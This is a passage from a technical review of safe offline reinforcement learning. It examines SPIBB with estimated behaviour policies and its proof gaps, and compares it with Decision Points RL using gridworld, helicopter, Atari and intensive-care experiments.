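The loss depends mainly on the amount of data. With enough data, SPIBB is almost as reliable with an estimated behaviour policy as with the true one, although it may improve less. With little data, SPIBB can lose nearly all of its average gain, and its worst policies perform even worse. Simão and colleagues report a small loss, while Sharma and colleagues report a large one, probably because they tested different kinds of behaviour policy and measured the results differently.

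### Estimating from frequencies

The simplest estimate of an action's probability is the share of recorded visits to a state in which the behaviour policy took that action:

$$\hat\pi_b(a|s) = \begin{cases} n(s,a)/n(s) & \text{if } n(s) > 0,\\ 1/|A| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of recorded visits to the state and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The result is the *estimated baseline*. SPIBB uses it wherever it would have used the true probabilities, both in training and in the final policy.

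SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's probabilities only for rare state-action pairs, which have the fewest examples to estimate from. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action 10% of the time and the threshold is 20.

| Visits to the state | Expected examples of the action | Chance that the action is missing | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 0.095 |
| 30 | 3 | 4% | 0.055 |
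| 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.030 |
| 200 | 20 | under one in a billion | 0.021 |

Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action with probability 0.1 in some state. With ten visits to that state, the typical error in the estimated probability is about as large as the probability itself. In 35% of such datasets the action never appears, so its estimated probability is zero and the new policy never takes it. With 200 visits the estimate is fairly good, but the action then has about 20 examples, so SPIBB no longer needs to copy its probability.

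The error does less harm in states with many visits. In the clinic, the specialist gives treatment B to 2% of patients, and an estimate of that rate from 102 records has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. With that many records, an estimate of 20%, the wrong value that sent every patient to the specialist in the earlier example, is practically impossible. With only ten records, the estimate is 20% or more in 1.6% of datasets, and B is missing from 82% of them.

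$\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB also drops rare actions, but only when their recorded results look worse than another action's. The frequency estimate drops actions that happened not to occur in the data and which therefore have no recorded results.

In states that never occur in the data, the estimated behaviour policy gives every action the same probability. For a kind of patient missing from the clinic's data, SPIBB would therefore choose a treatment at random, whereas with the true policy it would do what the clinic's doctors do.

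Adding one imaginary example of each action to every state would avoid zeros. With ten visits and four actions, an action missing from the data would then get a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. That is close to the truth if the action's real probability is 10%, but if doctors avoid the action because it is dangerous, a policy that copies the estimate would still take it 7% of the time. Simão and colleagues suggest that estimates with such prior assumptions should also work, provided the estimated policy could have produced the data.

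### An error that no threshold removes

Simão and colleagues prove a theorem for any method that achieves safe policy improvement when it knows the behaviour policy. If the method has a shortfall of at most $\zeta$ with probability $1-\delta$, then with the frequency estimate it has a shortfall of at most

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

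with probability $1-\delta-2\delta'$. Here $N$ is the number of trajectories, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\delta'$ is a tolerated chance of error that the user chooses for the estimation. Both shortfalls are relative to the true behaviour policy.

With 50 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, 1,000 trajectories and $\delta' = 0.05$, the extra error is about 22 times the largest reward. If no reward is negative, every return lies between 0 and 20 times the largest reward, so the guarantee rules out no possible return. Reducing the extra error to the size of the largest reward takes about 490,000 trajectories.

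The extra term does not depend on the count threshold. Raising the threshold makes SPIBB copy more of the estimated baseline, and with a high enough threshold it returns the estimated baseline, which may perform worse than the real behaviour policy. Simão and colleagues point out that a term like this is unavoidable. Without one, you could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of doing about as well as that policy.

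The extra error depends on the number of trajectories, not the number of recorded steps. A few long trajectories may contain many steps and still be unrepresentative, because the later steps in a trajectory depend on the earlier ones. The extra error also grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas SPIBB's own error term grows only with its logarithm. In the example, increasing the number of actions from 4 to 40 raises the extra error from 22 to 69.

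SPIBB's own error term is even larger, at about 280 for the same problem with a threshold of 7, if no return exceeds 1. Estimating the behaviour policy therefore adds less than a tenth to a bound that was already far too loose to be useful.

### Two gaps in the proof

The proof splits the comparison into two parts:

$$\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) = \underbrace{\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\hat\pi_b)}_{\text{new policy against the estimate}} + \underbrace{\rho(\hat\pi_b) - \rho(\pi_b)}_{\text{estimate against the true policy}},$$

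where $\hat\pi$ is the policy trained with the estimated baseline. Each part relies on an informal argument.

For the first part, Simão and colleagues treat the estimated baseline as if it had collected the data, so that SPIBB's theorem applies to it. They argue that the recorded actions are more likely under the frequency estimate than under the true policy. This is true of every dataset, however misleading. If an action with a probability of 10% is missing from ten visits to a state, the estimate gives it zero probability and fits those ten choices better than the true policy does. SPIBB's theorem allows failure in a share $\delta$ of the datasets that a policy fixed in advance might produce, but it does not cover a policy chosen afterwards to fit the data.

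A contrived method shows that the argument cannot hold for every algorithm, although the theorem is stated for all of them. The method returns the policy it is given, unless that policy's probabilities exactly match the recorded frequencies, in which case it returns the worst policy available. Suppose the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two treatments for each of two kinds of patient, and the dataset has 100 records of each kind. The frequencies exactly match the true probabilities in only 0.6% of datasets, so the method is safe when it is given the true policy. A policy estimated from the frequencies always matches them, so the method then always returns the worst policy. With enough data, the extra error the theorem allows for estimation is too small to cover this loss.

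SPIBB does not do this, and its guarantee may well still hold. In a problem with a single decision, the results of each treatment are still independent trials given the number of patients who received it. With several decisions, later counts depend on earlier results, so a proof would have to account for that dependence. Splitting the data, so that one half provides the estimate and SPIBB trains on the other, doesn't solve the problem either. The estimate no longer depends on the training data, but it still differs from the policy that collected them.

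The second part of the proof compares how often the estimated and true policies visit each state-action pair, because visits multiplied by mean rewards give a policy's performance. Simão and colleagues measure how far each policy's visits are from those in the dataset and add the two distances. They prove a bound on the true policy's distance. They use the same bound for the estimated policy, arguing that because the estimate comes from the dataset, a "positive correlation" should bring it closer to the dataset than an independent sample would be.

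This is right on average but not for every dataset. Suppose 100 trajectories begin with a choice between actions $a$ and $b$, which the behaviour policy takes with equal probability. Action $a$ leads to a left-hand or right-hand region with equal probability, and $b$ always leads to the right, so the true policy goes left 25% of the time. If the dataset happens to contain 60 choices of $a$, of which 25 led left, then 25% of its trajectories go left, exactly matching the true policy. But the estimated baseline takes $a$ 60% of the time, so it would go left 30% of the time. Over many datasets, the estimate is closer to the recorded frequency, with a typical gap of 3.5 percentage points compared with 4.3 for the true policy.

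The proof needs a bound that holds with high probability, which an average tendency does not provide. The bound for the true policy also assumes that this policy collected the data, so applying it to the estimated policy repeats the assumption from the first part. The theorem's conclusion is plausible, but the published proof does not establish it. The original guarantee for Soft-SPIBB, the version by Nadjahi and colleagues that gives each state a budget for changes, also relied on a false assumption.

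### The cost as a difference in performance

Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the cost of estimation in a more direct way. Their method learns a compressed description of each state by predicting the recorded actions, and then trains an ordinary offline method on that description. They prove that the new policy's performance is at least

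$$\rho(\pi_b) + \text{estimated gain} - \epsilon_\Delta - \epsilon_\beta.$$

The estimated gain is relative to the estimated baseline, and $\epsilon_\Delta$ limits the error in that gain. The last term, $\epsilon_\beta$, limits how much worse the estimated baseline performs than the real behaviour policy. It can be zero even when many of the estimated probabilities are wrong, as long as the errors only shift probability between equally good actions.

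Zang and colleagues also bound $\epsilon_\beta$, but their bound includes the average distance between the true and estimated action probabilities, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true policy. Their theorem also assumes a bound on $\epsilon_\Delta$. For SPIBB with an estimated baseline, they cite Simão and colleagues' paper, so the gap in the first part of that paper's proof remains.

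### Random problems

Simão and colleagues tested the frequency estimate on random problems like those of Laroche and colleagues, with 50 states, 4 actions and datasets of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. They ran each setting 250,000 times. They report results for a strong baseline ($\eta = 0.9$) and say that a weak one gave similar results.

The estimated baseline on its own did slightly worse on average than the true policy with small datasets, but caught up quickly as the data grew. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both had slightly higher averages with the estimated policy than with the true one.

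Simão and colleagues attribute this surprising result to how the learner responds to errors in the estimate. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0 in some state, and both are rare in the data. The state is worth 0.5, the same as an alternative route that avoids it. The estimated probability of the good action is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. If it is 0.7, the new policy goes to the state and gets 0.7, because it acts on the estimated probabilities. If it is 0.3, the new policy takes the other route and gets 0.5. The average is 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 available with the true policy. This works only if the learner's estimate of which action is better is fairly accurate.

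The absence of some actions from the data may also have helped, because the actions these strong baselines seldom take are mostly bad. An estimate of zero removes such an action from the new policy, while SPIBB with the true probabilities has to keep taking it.

On small datasets, estimating the behaviour policy lowered SPIBB's *1%-quantile*, the score that 99% of runs exceed. It was then close to the 1%-quantile of the estimated baseline, because SPIBB changes the baseline little when most state-action pairs are rare. With around 100 trajectories, it was close to that of SPIBB with the true policy. The theorem cannot be used to predict when the loss becomes small, because its extra error for 100 trajectories is 70, while returns in these problems cannot exceed 1.

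Earlier SPIBB tests used the 1%-CVaR, which averages the runs below the 1%-quantile and so reflects how severe rare failures are. Two methods can both have a 1%-quantile of −0.5 even if the worst 1% of runs average −0.6 for one and −3 for the other.

### The helicopter

In continuous problems no state repeats, so Simão and colleagues tried two other ways to estimate the behaviour policy on the simulated helicopter. One replaces the counts in the frequency formula with pseudo-counts. The other trains a neural network on 80% of the data to predict the recorded action and uses the rest to decide when to stop training.

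The experiment used 1,000 generated datasets of each size. The table shows the new policy's mean score, the 1%-quantile of its scores and the share of runs in which it scored above the behaviour policy's average of 2.27.

| Method | Behaviour policy used | 3,000 steps: share above | Mean | 1%-quantile | 10,000 steps: share above | Mean | 1%-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | true | 49.9% | 2.27 | 2.18 | 49.9% | 2.27 | 2.18 |
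| No improvement | neural estimate | 0.2% | 1.47 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| No improvement | count-based estimate | 0% | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0% | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| SPIBB | true | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB | neural estimate | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB | count-based estimate | 51.4% | 2.23 | 1.21 | 93.0% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | true | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
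| Soft-SPIBB | neural estimate | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB | count-based estimate | 78.5% | 2.66 | 1.51 | 98.0% | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | none | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | none | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

(The behaviour policy is above its own average about half the time because each measurement is noisy.)

Simão and colleagues summarise their results as showing little loss of performance, which is fair for Soft-SPIBB with 10,000 steps but not for SPIBB with 3,000. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB's average gain over the behaviour policy fell from 0.58 with the true policy to 0.02 with the neural estimate. The next table shows how much of the average gain remained when an estimate replaced the true policy.

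| Method and estimate | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, neural | 3% | 65% |
| SPIBB, count-based | none | 45% |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural | 29% | 81% |
| Soft-SPIBB, count-based | 54% | 93% |

On the larger datasets, the loss looks smaller when measured by the share of runs above the baseline. SPIBB's share falls only from 99.2% to 97.3% with the neural estimate, because its margin over the baseline was wide enough that most runs stayed above it despite the loss.

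The estimated baselines were poor policies. With 3,000 steps, the neural one scored 1.47, compared with 2.27 for the true policy, probably because small errors led the helicopter into states where the estimate was even worse. SPIBB improved on this estimate by 0.82, more than its 0.58 improvement on the true policy, but because the estimate scored so low, the result was only about as good as the true policy.

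A better estimate of the behaviour policy didn't always lead to a better final policy. The count-based estimate scored lower than the neural one at both sizes, yet Soft-SPIBB had a higher average with it. The count-based estimate mixes the actions from neighbouring states, and Soft-SPIBB may be able to correct this where there are enough records. In the worst 1% of runs, though, both methods did better with the neural estimate at both sizes.

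Among the methods that had no access to the true policy, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB were much safer than the others. With 10,000 steps, RaMDP had a higher average than SPIBB, but its 1%-quantile was 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB with the neural estimate. With 3,000 steps, RaMDP did worse than even the estimated baselines. So someone with only the recorded actions still has good reason to prefer SPIBB with an estimated policy to these alternatives.

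The researchers used the simulator to choose the thresholds and budgets, and found that performance was stable over a wide range of settings. A hospital could not tune them this way, but the stability suggests that a slightly different setting might not perform much worse.

### A gridworld with a careless expert

Sharma and colleagues compared SPIBB with the true and estimated behaviour policies on a 10×10 gridworld and found that CVaR was clearly worse with the estimate. They drew 500 datasets of 10 to 500 trajectories and used a threshold of 20. Their own method, Decision Points RL, does not use the true policy and did better than SPIBB.

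The type of behaviour policy probably explains much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues use a "careless" expert that acts optimally in most states but takes the worst action 90% of the time in a few others, so the good actions in those few states are rare. Estimating a rare action's probability as zero removes these good actions, whereas in the random problems it could help because the rare actions were mostly bad.

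With ten independent choices in a careless state, the chance that all ten are the worst action is again 35%. The estimate would then give that action a probability of 1. Suppose the worst action is to walk into a wall and only one direction leads out. In this gridworld, a move goes as intended 90% of the time and is otherwise random. An expert that walks into the wall 90% of the time and chooses the right direction the other 10% gets out after about 9 attempts on average. A policy that always walks into the wall gets out only when a random move goes in the right direction, which takes about 40 attempts on average.

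The small amount of data adds to the problem. The shortest route across the grid takes 18 moves. If the expert needs about 25, ten trajectories contain about 250 moves, or fewer than one for each of the 400 state-action pairs. With a threshold of 20, nearly every pair is then rare, and SPIBB returns a policy close to the estimated baseline. Simão and colleagues used a threshold of 7 on a problem with half as many states, so SPIBB needed less data before it could depart from the estimate. Even so, they also found a loss in the worst runs on small datasets.

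Simão and colleagues emphasise the average, which rose slightly on the random problems, and measure bad runs by the 1%-quantile, while Sharma and colleagues emphasise CVaR. A policy that loses its only way out of a careless state would affect CVaR much more than the average. However, CVaR is less precise with 500 datasets, because at the 5% level, which Sharma and colleagues use in another test, it is the mean of only 25 runs.

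The choice of estimator may also matter. For their Atari games, Sharma and colleagues estimated the behaviour policy with random forests, which predict an action by combining many decision trees. If they did the same in the gridworld, the estimate may have mixed up states where the expert is careless with neighbouring states, which could make the estimated expert careless where the real one is competent, or the reverse. Using simple action frequencies for each state avoids this mixing but requires enough visits to every state.

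Each group was also testing its own method. Simão and colleagues include two of SPIBB's developers, and Sharma and colleagues were proposing a competitor. A fairer test would use both types of behaviour policy, the same estimator and the same measure of bad runs.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on SPIBB have not settled the disagreement. In 2025, Engelen and colleagues still defined the problem as improving on a *given* behaviour policy, so their tighter guarantees do not account for the loss from estimating it.

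*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also treats the baseline as known in its theory but uses the frequency estimate in all its experiments, even in the large Pacman maze. It never runs SPIBB with the true baseline, so its results don't show how much of SPIBB's poor performance on small datasets comes from the estimate.

Estimating the baseline from action frequencies is hard in Pacman because a small dataset contains only a small fraction of the states. In all other states, the estimated baseline moves at random. The real baseline was already half random, so this may lose less than it would with a competent baseline. The shield, which forbids actions whose worst-case risk is too high, also applies to the estimated baseline. It can block some of the dangerous moves that the estimate introduces, but it cannot restore a good action that the estimate has lost.

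*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) takes a different approach for problems with a single decision, such as choosing one treatment per patient. Its learner can abstain for some patients, and a safe version then uses a baseline policy for them. This version adopts the resulting policy only if a cautious estimate from separate data shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it kept the rate of false approvals at or below 5%.

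The main guarantees in *Policy Learning with Abstention* assume that we know the probability with which doctors chose each recorded treatment. The paper extends them to unknown probabilities with a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines a model of those probabilities with a model of the treatments' results. The remaining error depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so if each model is off by 10%, an error of about 1% remains.

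Doubly robust methods use the estimated behaviour probabilities to evaluate a policy, and a second model can correct errors in that evaluation. This doesn't solve SPIBB's problem, because its policy copies the estimated probabilities for actions that are rare in the data, so any errors in them become part of the policy.

SPIBB can avoid this part of the loss if the behaviour policy is still available when the new policy is in use. In each state, the behaviour policy proposes an action. The new policy takes that action if it is rare in the data for that state, and otherwise takes the best well-observed action. This produces exactly the probabilities that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB requires, even if they are unknown. Training would still need the estimate, so an error in it could still lead the new policy to send too many patients to the specialist.

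## Can a count threshold work without knowing the behaviour policy?

A count threshold can work without the behaviour policy's probabilities if the behaviour policy can still make the decisions that the new policy leaves open. Decision Points RL (DPRL), by Sharma and colleagues, recommends an action only if it is frequent in the data and its recorded results are at least as good as the behaviour policy's average. Otherwise, it defers to the behaviour policy. DPRL's safety bound is about ten times tighter than SPIBB's, but at practical thresholds it is still too loose to rule out any outcome. The published proof also has gaps.

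The idea has a forerunner in intensive care. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whose doctors had chosen different treatments. They reduced 102,844 hourly time points to 19 such groups. Their policy chose treatments only for those groups and otherwise followed usual practice. People can check 19 recommendations one by one, and the researchers questioned some of them. For two groups with the most severe low pressure, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment.

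Sharma and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that study, added a count threshold and a safety theorem. They released a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### The algorithm

For a finite number of states, DPRL works as follows:

1. For each state, average the returns that followed the first visit in each recorded episode. This gives $\hat V^{\pi_b}(s)$, an estimate of what the behaviour policy earns from there. Average the returns after each action in the same way to get $\hat Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$.
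2. In each state, keep the actions that are both frequent and at least as good as the average:
$$\mathcal{A}_s = \{a : \hat Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)-\hat V^{\pi_b}(s)\ge 0,\;\; n(s,a)\ge N_\wedge\}.$$
3. Call a state a *decision point* if it has at least one such action.
4. Build a smaller decision process that contains only the decision points. Everything that happened between two of them becomes one long step, with its reward and discount averaged from the records.
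5. Use policy iteration to find the best choice among the kept actions at each decision point.
6. When the policy is in use, take the chosen action at decision points and defer in all other states.

None of these steps uses the behaviour policy's probabilities. SPIBB needs them to estimate the value of a later state where the policy sometimes takes rare actions. DPRL uses the returns that the behaviour policy collected, which already include the effects of its rare actions.

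Suppose a clinic has records of 200 first visits and uses a count threshold of 20. Patients can rest, take a drug or see a specialist. Those who see the specialist have a scan first, and the scans vary so much that no result appears more than a few times. The specialist then chooses treatment A or C.

| Decision | Option | Patients | Average return | Average for the state | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
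| First visit | rest | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | no |
| First visit | drug | 80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | yes |
| First visit | referral | 60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | yes |
| Specialist | A | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | no |
| Specialist | C | 30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | yes |

The specialist sees patients two steps after the first visit, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ a referral has an average return of $0.95^2 \times 0.75 = 0.68$. The drug is the best first choice based on past results alone. But C is the only option left at the specialist, which raises the value of a referral to $0.95^2 \times 0.90 = 0.81$. DPRL therefore refers every patient and has the specialist give C. The doctors still make any decisions needed after the scan.

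The formulas for step 4, as printed in the preprint, count only records that reach another decision point. The specialist's patients never do, so C would have no recorded result. Anyone who implements the method has to treat the end of an episode as a decision point too. Otherwise, if half the patients died after a treatment and the other half reached another decision point, only the survivors would count towards the treatment's value.

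### What happens to rare actions

DPRL never takes a rare action at a decision point, but it still includes the results of rare actions in the state's average. This protects it from the main weakness of a filter that simply forbids rare actions, which is that it can remove a good one. The table applies both rules, with a threshold of 20, to two earlier examples, the two trials of B and the better but rarer treatment D.

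| Recorded successes | Average for the state | DPRL | True success rate | If rare actions are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 of 100, B: 2 of 2 | 0.706 | defers | 0.692 | 0.70 |
| A: 70 of 100, B: 1 of 2 | 0.696 | gives A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A: 70 of 100, B: 0 of 2 | 0.686 | gives A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C: 13 of 22, D: 16 of 18 | 0.725 | defers | 0.735 | 0.60 |

In the last row, D's good results raise the average above C's, so DPRL leaves the decision to the doctors. In the first row, two lucky trials of B have the same effect, and the clinic misses a small gain.

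The comparison with the average also excludes some useful actions, because DPRL values each action under the doctors' present habits, even if the action would be excellent once those habits improved. In the earlier example, SPIBB moved the specialist's patients from treatment A to the better treatment C and ended up referring everyone, for a true value of about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the drug. DPRL would drop referral in step 2, because referral was worth only about 0.74 under the specialist's old habits, which is below the first-visit average. It would then stay at 0.80 however much data arrived. In the 200-patient example, referral passed only because the poor results of rest pulled the average down.

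The count is the rule's only safety margin. Suppose doctors divide patients equally between two treatments with success rates of 70% and 60%, and the data contain 20 trials of each. In about a fifth of datasets, the worse treatment has the better record, so DPRL chooses it for every patient and the success rate falls from 65% to 60%. The loss is modest because the treatments are similar. A wrong choice between very different treatments would lose more, but it is also much less likely.

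### Counting neighbours

When states don't repeat, DPRL looks up the recorded states within a radius $r$ of the current one. It estimates the state's value by averaging the returns of all these neighbours, and each action's value by averaging the returns of the neighbours where that action was taken. The rule for keeping actions is the same. If any actions pass, DPRL takes the one among them with the highest average, and otherwise it defers.

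SPIBB's pseudo-count gives closer records more weight, whereas this method counts each record inside the radius once and ignores the rest. Increasing the radius yields more decision points but mixes in less similar cases. The program stores the records in a *ball tree*, a data structure that groups nearby points, so it can find neighbours without comparing every pair of records. It still has to keep the whole dataset for as long as the policy is in use.

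The continuous version plans only one step ahead. It estimates each action's value as if the behaviour policy chose every later action, and doesn't update that estimate to reflect its own later recommendations. In the 200-patient example, it would recommend the drug, which averages 0.70, and miss the combination of a referral and treatment C. Sharma and colleagues list planning over several steps as future work.

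### The bound and its proof

For a finite number of states, Sharma and colleagues state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi_{\text{DP}})-\rho(\pi_b)\;\ge\;-\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{C(N_\wedge)}{\delta}},$$

where $C(N_\wedge)$ is the number of state-action pairs that reach the threshold in the dataset.

The proof starts from the *performance difference lemma*, a standard result that compares two policies one decision at a time:

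$$\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_b)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)-V^{\pi_b}(s)\big].$$

The difference in brackets is the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the behaviour policy than to follow the behaviour policy from the start. The average is taken over the states and actions that the new policy reaches, with later steps discounted.

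Where DPRL defers, it follows the behaviour policy, so its average advantage is zero. At decision points, every kept action has an estimated advantage of at least zero, so if the estimates are accurate to within $\epsilon$, its true advantage is at least $-\epsilon$. The total shortfall relative to the behaviour policy is then at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a concentration inequality for averages over $N_\wedge$ returns. The argument doesn't use the planning in step 5, because the bound holds for any choice among the kept actions. Scholl and colleagues used the same argument for their repaired soft limit, which also requires the new policy to be advantageous.

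With 100 qualifying pairs, $N_\wedge = 20$, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, DPRL's bound allows a shortfall of about 12. SPIBB's error term is 128 for a problem with 25 states and 4 actions (100 pairs in total). Neither figure is informative, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 304,000 observations per pair with DPRL's formula and 33 million with SPIBB's.

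Sharma and colleagues attribute the tighter bound mainly to $C(N_\wedge)$, which replaces the size of the whole problem. In this example, the shorter logarithm reduces the bound by a factor of 1.8 and the smaller constant in front by a factor of 5.7. The number of qualifying pairs has little effect by itself, since reducing it from 100 to 10 would only lower the bound from 12 to 10. The logarithm matters far more in large problems, because SPIBB's logarithm contains $2^{|S|}$. DPRL avoids that factor by comparing average returns instead of estimating where each action leads.

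### Gaps in the proof

The theorem has $1/N_\wedge$ under the root, but the last line of its proof has $1/(2N_\wedge)$, which would lower the 12 to about 9. The preceding steps of the proof give the larger figure.

A more serious problem is that the same data determine which state-action pairs qualify and how good they look. The proof bounds the probability of a large error for one pair and multiplies that bound by the number of qualifying pairs. That step requires a list of pairs fixed in advance, but $C(N_\wedge)$ depends on which pairs reached the threshold in the data. The formula does allow for picking the best-looking actions among the qualifying pairs, because it counts all of those pairs, including the ones with poor results.

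Other work on safe improvement handles this kind of selection explicitly. *Policy Learning with Abstention*, which covers single decisions, uses half of the data to find a set of nearly optimal policies. It uses the other half to choose among versions of these policies that abstain where they disagree with the best one. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise while narrowing down the candidate policies, so that no single record has much influence on the selection. It then corrects the lower bounds of the remaining candidates and returns the baseline if none qualifies.

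The proof also assumes that returns are independent, which they may not be. Returns from separate episodes can be independent, but the threshold counts visits, and one episode may visit the same state-action pair many times. In some states of the gridworld described earlier, the careless expert walks into a wall about eight times before it gets out. Twenty recorded visits could therefore come from three episodes, while the formula treats them as 20 independent returns.

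Even with one return per episode, the two averages overlap because every return that counts towards an action also counts towards the state. Sharma and colleagues split the overlapping returns into pieces and treat the pieces as independent. But if doctors give treatment A only after treatment B has failed and the patient is back in the same state, whether a record contains A depends on how B turned out. The earlier pieces are then not independent of how the proof groups the records.

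A cruder argument avoids these problems. It counts episodes instead of visits, bounds the errors of the two averages separately and allows for every pair in the problem, whether or not it qualifies. The shortfall is then at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

which is about 18 in the example. This version depends on the size of the problem, contrary to the claim in the preprint, but only weakly. For 250,000 states and 4 actions it is about 26, while SPIBB's error term is over 10,000.

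The theorem for continuous states subtracts a further $3\epsilon_r$, where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest difference in true action values within a neighbourhood. More data doesn't reduce this term, and nobody can calculate it without the true values. The theorem also assumes one neighbour per episode, but Sharma and colleagues use all neighbours in practice to make the averages less variable. A patient whose condition barely changes for a day could then supply many of the observations needed to pass the threshold.

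### Two problems built to defeat other methods

Sharma and colleagues designed two small problems to show where existing methods fail. In the first, the starting state has three actions. One leads to a "forest" of many good states, each rare in the data. Another leads to a similar forest of bad states. The third, which the behaviour policy usually takes, leads to a safe but mediocre path.

Suppose the data contain 100 entries into the good forest, spread over 50 states with two visits each. The average of those 100 returns is a reliable estimate, even though two visits are almost no evidence about any single state. The density filter by Liu and colleagues, which the comparison calls PQI, gives rare pairs a value of zero, so the good forest looks worthless. Lowering the filter's cut-off may also let the bad forest through. DPRL uses the 100 complete returns and defers to the behaviour policy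 once inside the forest. PQI's 5%-CVaR stayed low even with fairly large datasets.

In the second problem, one of the ten actions is best, one is mediocre, and eight are very bad but hard to recognise as bad from the data. The behaviour policy usually takes the mediocre action. Conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values without using counts, chose the mediocre action when its penalty was strong and the bad ones when it was weak. Neither it nor SPIBB consistently learned a safe policy. With a suitable threshold, DPRL excludes the eight bad actions.

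These problems suit DPRL because one well-observed choice matters a great deal and DPRL can leave the other decisions unchanged. SPIBB would have the advantage on a problem like the referral example, where the best first action looks poor until a later decision improves, but Sharma and colleagues did not include such a problem.

They also compared the bounds on the forest problem across 50 generated datasets, with thresholds of 1, 10 and 100 and various numbers of states. DPRL's bound was the tightest, and it grew more slowly than SPIBB's and PQI's as states were added.

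### Gridworld and Atari

In the 10×10 gridworld with the careless expert, DPRL matched the other methods on average, and its worst runs were better than theirs. The problem suits DPRL's rule because the average return is poor in a state where the expert takes the worst action 90% of the time, so a better action passes easily once it has enough examples. If the expert leaves such a state only by choosing the right direction or by a lucky slip, each episode that passes through the state contains about 0.9 examples of the right choice, and reaching a threshold of 20 takes about 23 such episodes.

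If the expert always takes the same action in a state, that action's average equals the state's average, so it passes the test once it is frequent enough. DPRL then recommends the action the expert already takes.

Raising the threshold lowered average performance but improved the worst runs. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to two effects. With a higher threshold, the optimal action was available in fewer states, but where several actions were available, DPRL picked a better one more often. They tried six thresholds between 1 and 30 and chose 20 for DPRL, SPIBB and PQI, which they could do because they had a simulator.

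The Atari tests used five games, with 100,000 recorded samples for each and 20 episodes to evaluate each trained policy. DPRL learned good policies in all five. But the preprint describes the behaviour policy in two incompatible ways. It was a careless expert that took the worst action half the time, according to the main text, but the appendix says it followed an optimal policy half the time and a "medium" policy the other half. The optimal policy was a neural network trained for 10 million steps, and the medium one was the same network after 1 million.

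If half the moves in the data were deliberately bad, there would be a great deal of room for improvement, and the poor results of those moves would be easy to detect. A half-trained network often makes reasonable moves, so the better action would stand out less. The results don't establish which of these cases DPRL can handle.

The comparison may also have favoured DPRL. SPIBB had to use an estimated behaviour policy, while DPRL could presumably use the real one whenever it deferred. Conservative Q-learning used a network with a single hidden layer of 16 nodes, because the tree-based models that SPIBB and PQI used don't work with its training objective. The best threshold for DPRL was 5 in every game, the lowest value tested, so a lower one might have done better still on average. With a threshold of 5 neighbours, the safety bound is even less informative than with 20.

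### Intensive-care records

The only real data came from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records. Sharma and colleagues selected patients with at least seven low blood-pressure readings in their first 72 hours. The policy could choose among 16 treatments, each combining one of four levels of intravenous fluid with one of four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 500 patient stays for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

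The weighted distance used to find similar patients drew on earlier work with clinical experts. For example, urine output and lactate (a sign of poor blood supply) each had a weight of 15, while creatinine (a measure of kidney function) had a weight of 3. The treatment had a weight of 10,000, which in effect prevented records of different treatments from counting as neighbours.

With a threshold of 50, DPRL deferred more than 95% of the time. Stays in the training data have about 58 recorded steps each, so at that rate a patient would get fewer than three recommendations per stay on average. A doctor could review those far more easily than a new recommendation at every step.

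DPRL was the only method with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. This estimate is weaker evidence than a simulated result, because nobody used the policy to treat patients. The threshold of 50 also offers less protection than it appears to, because if all neighbours count, one patient with a long, stable stay and unchanged treatment could supply nearly all of them.

### Who acts when the policy defers

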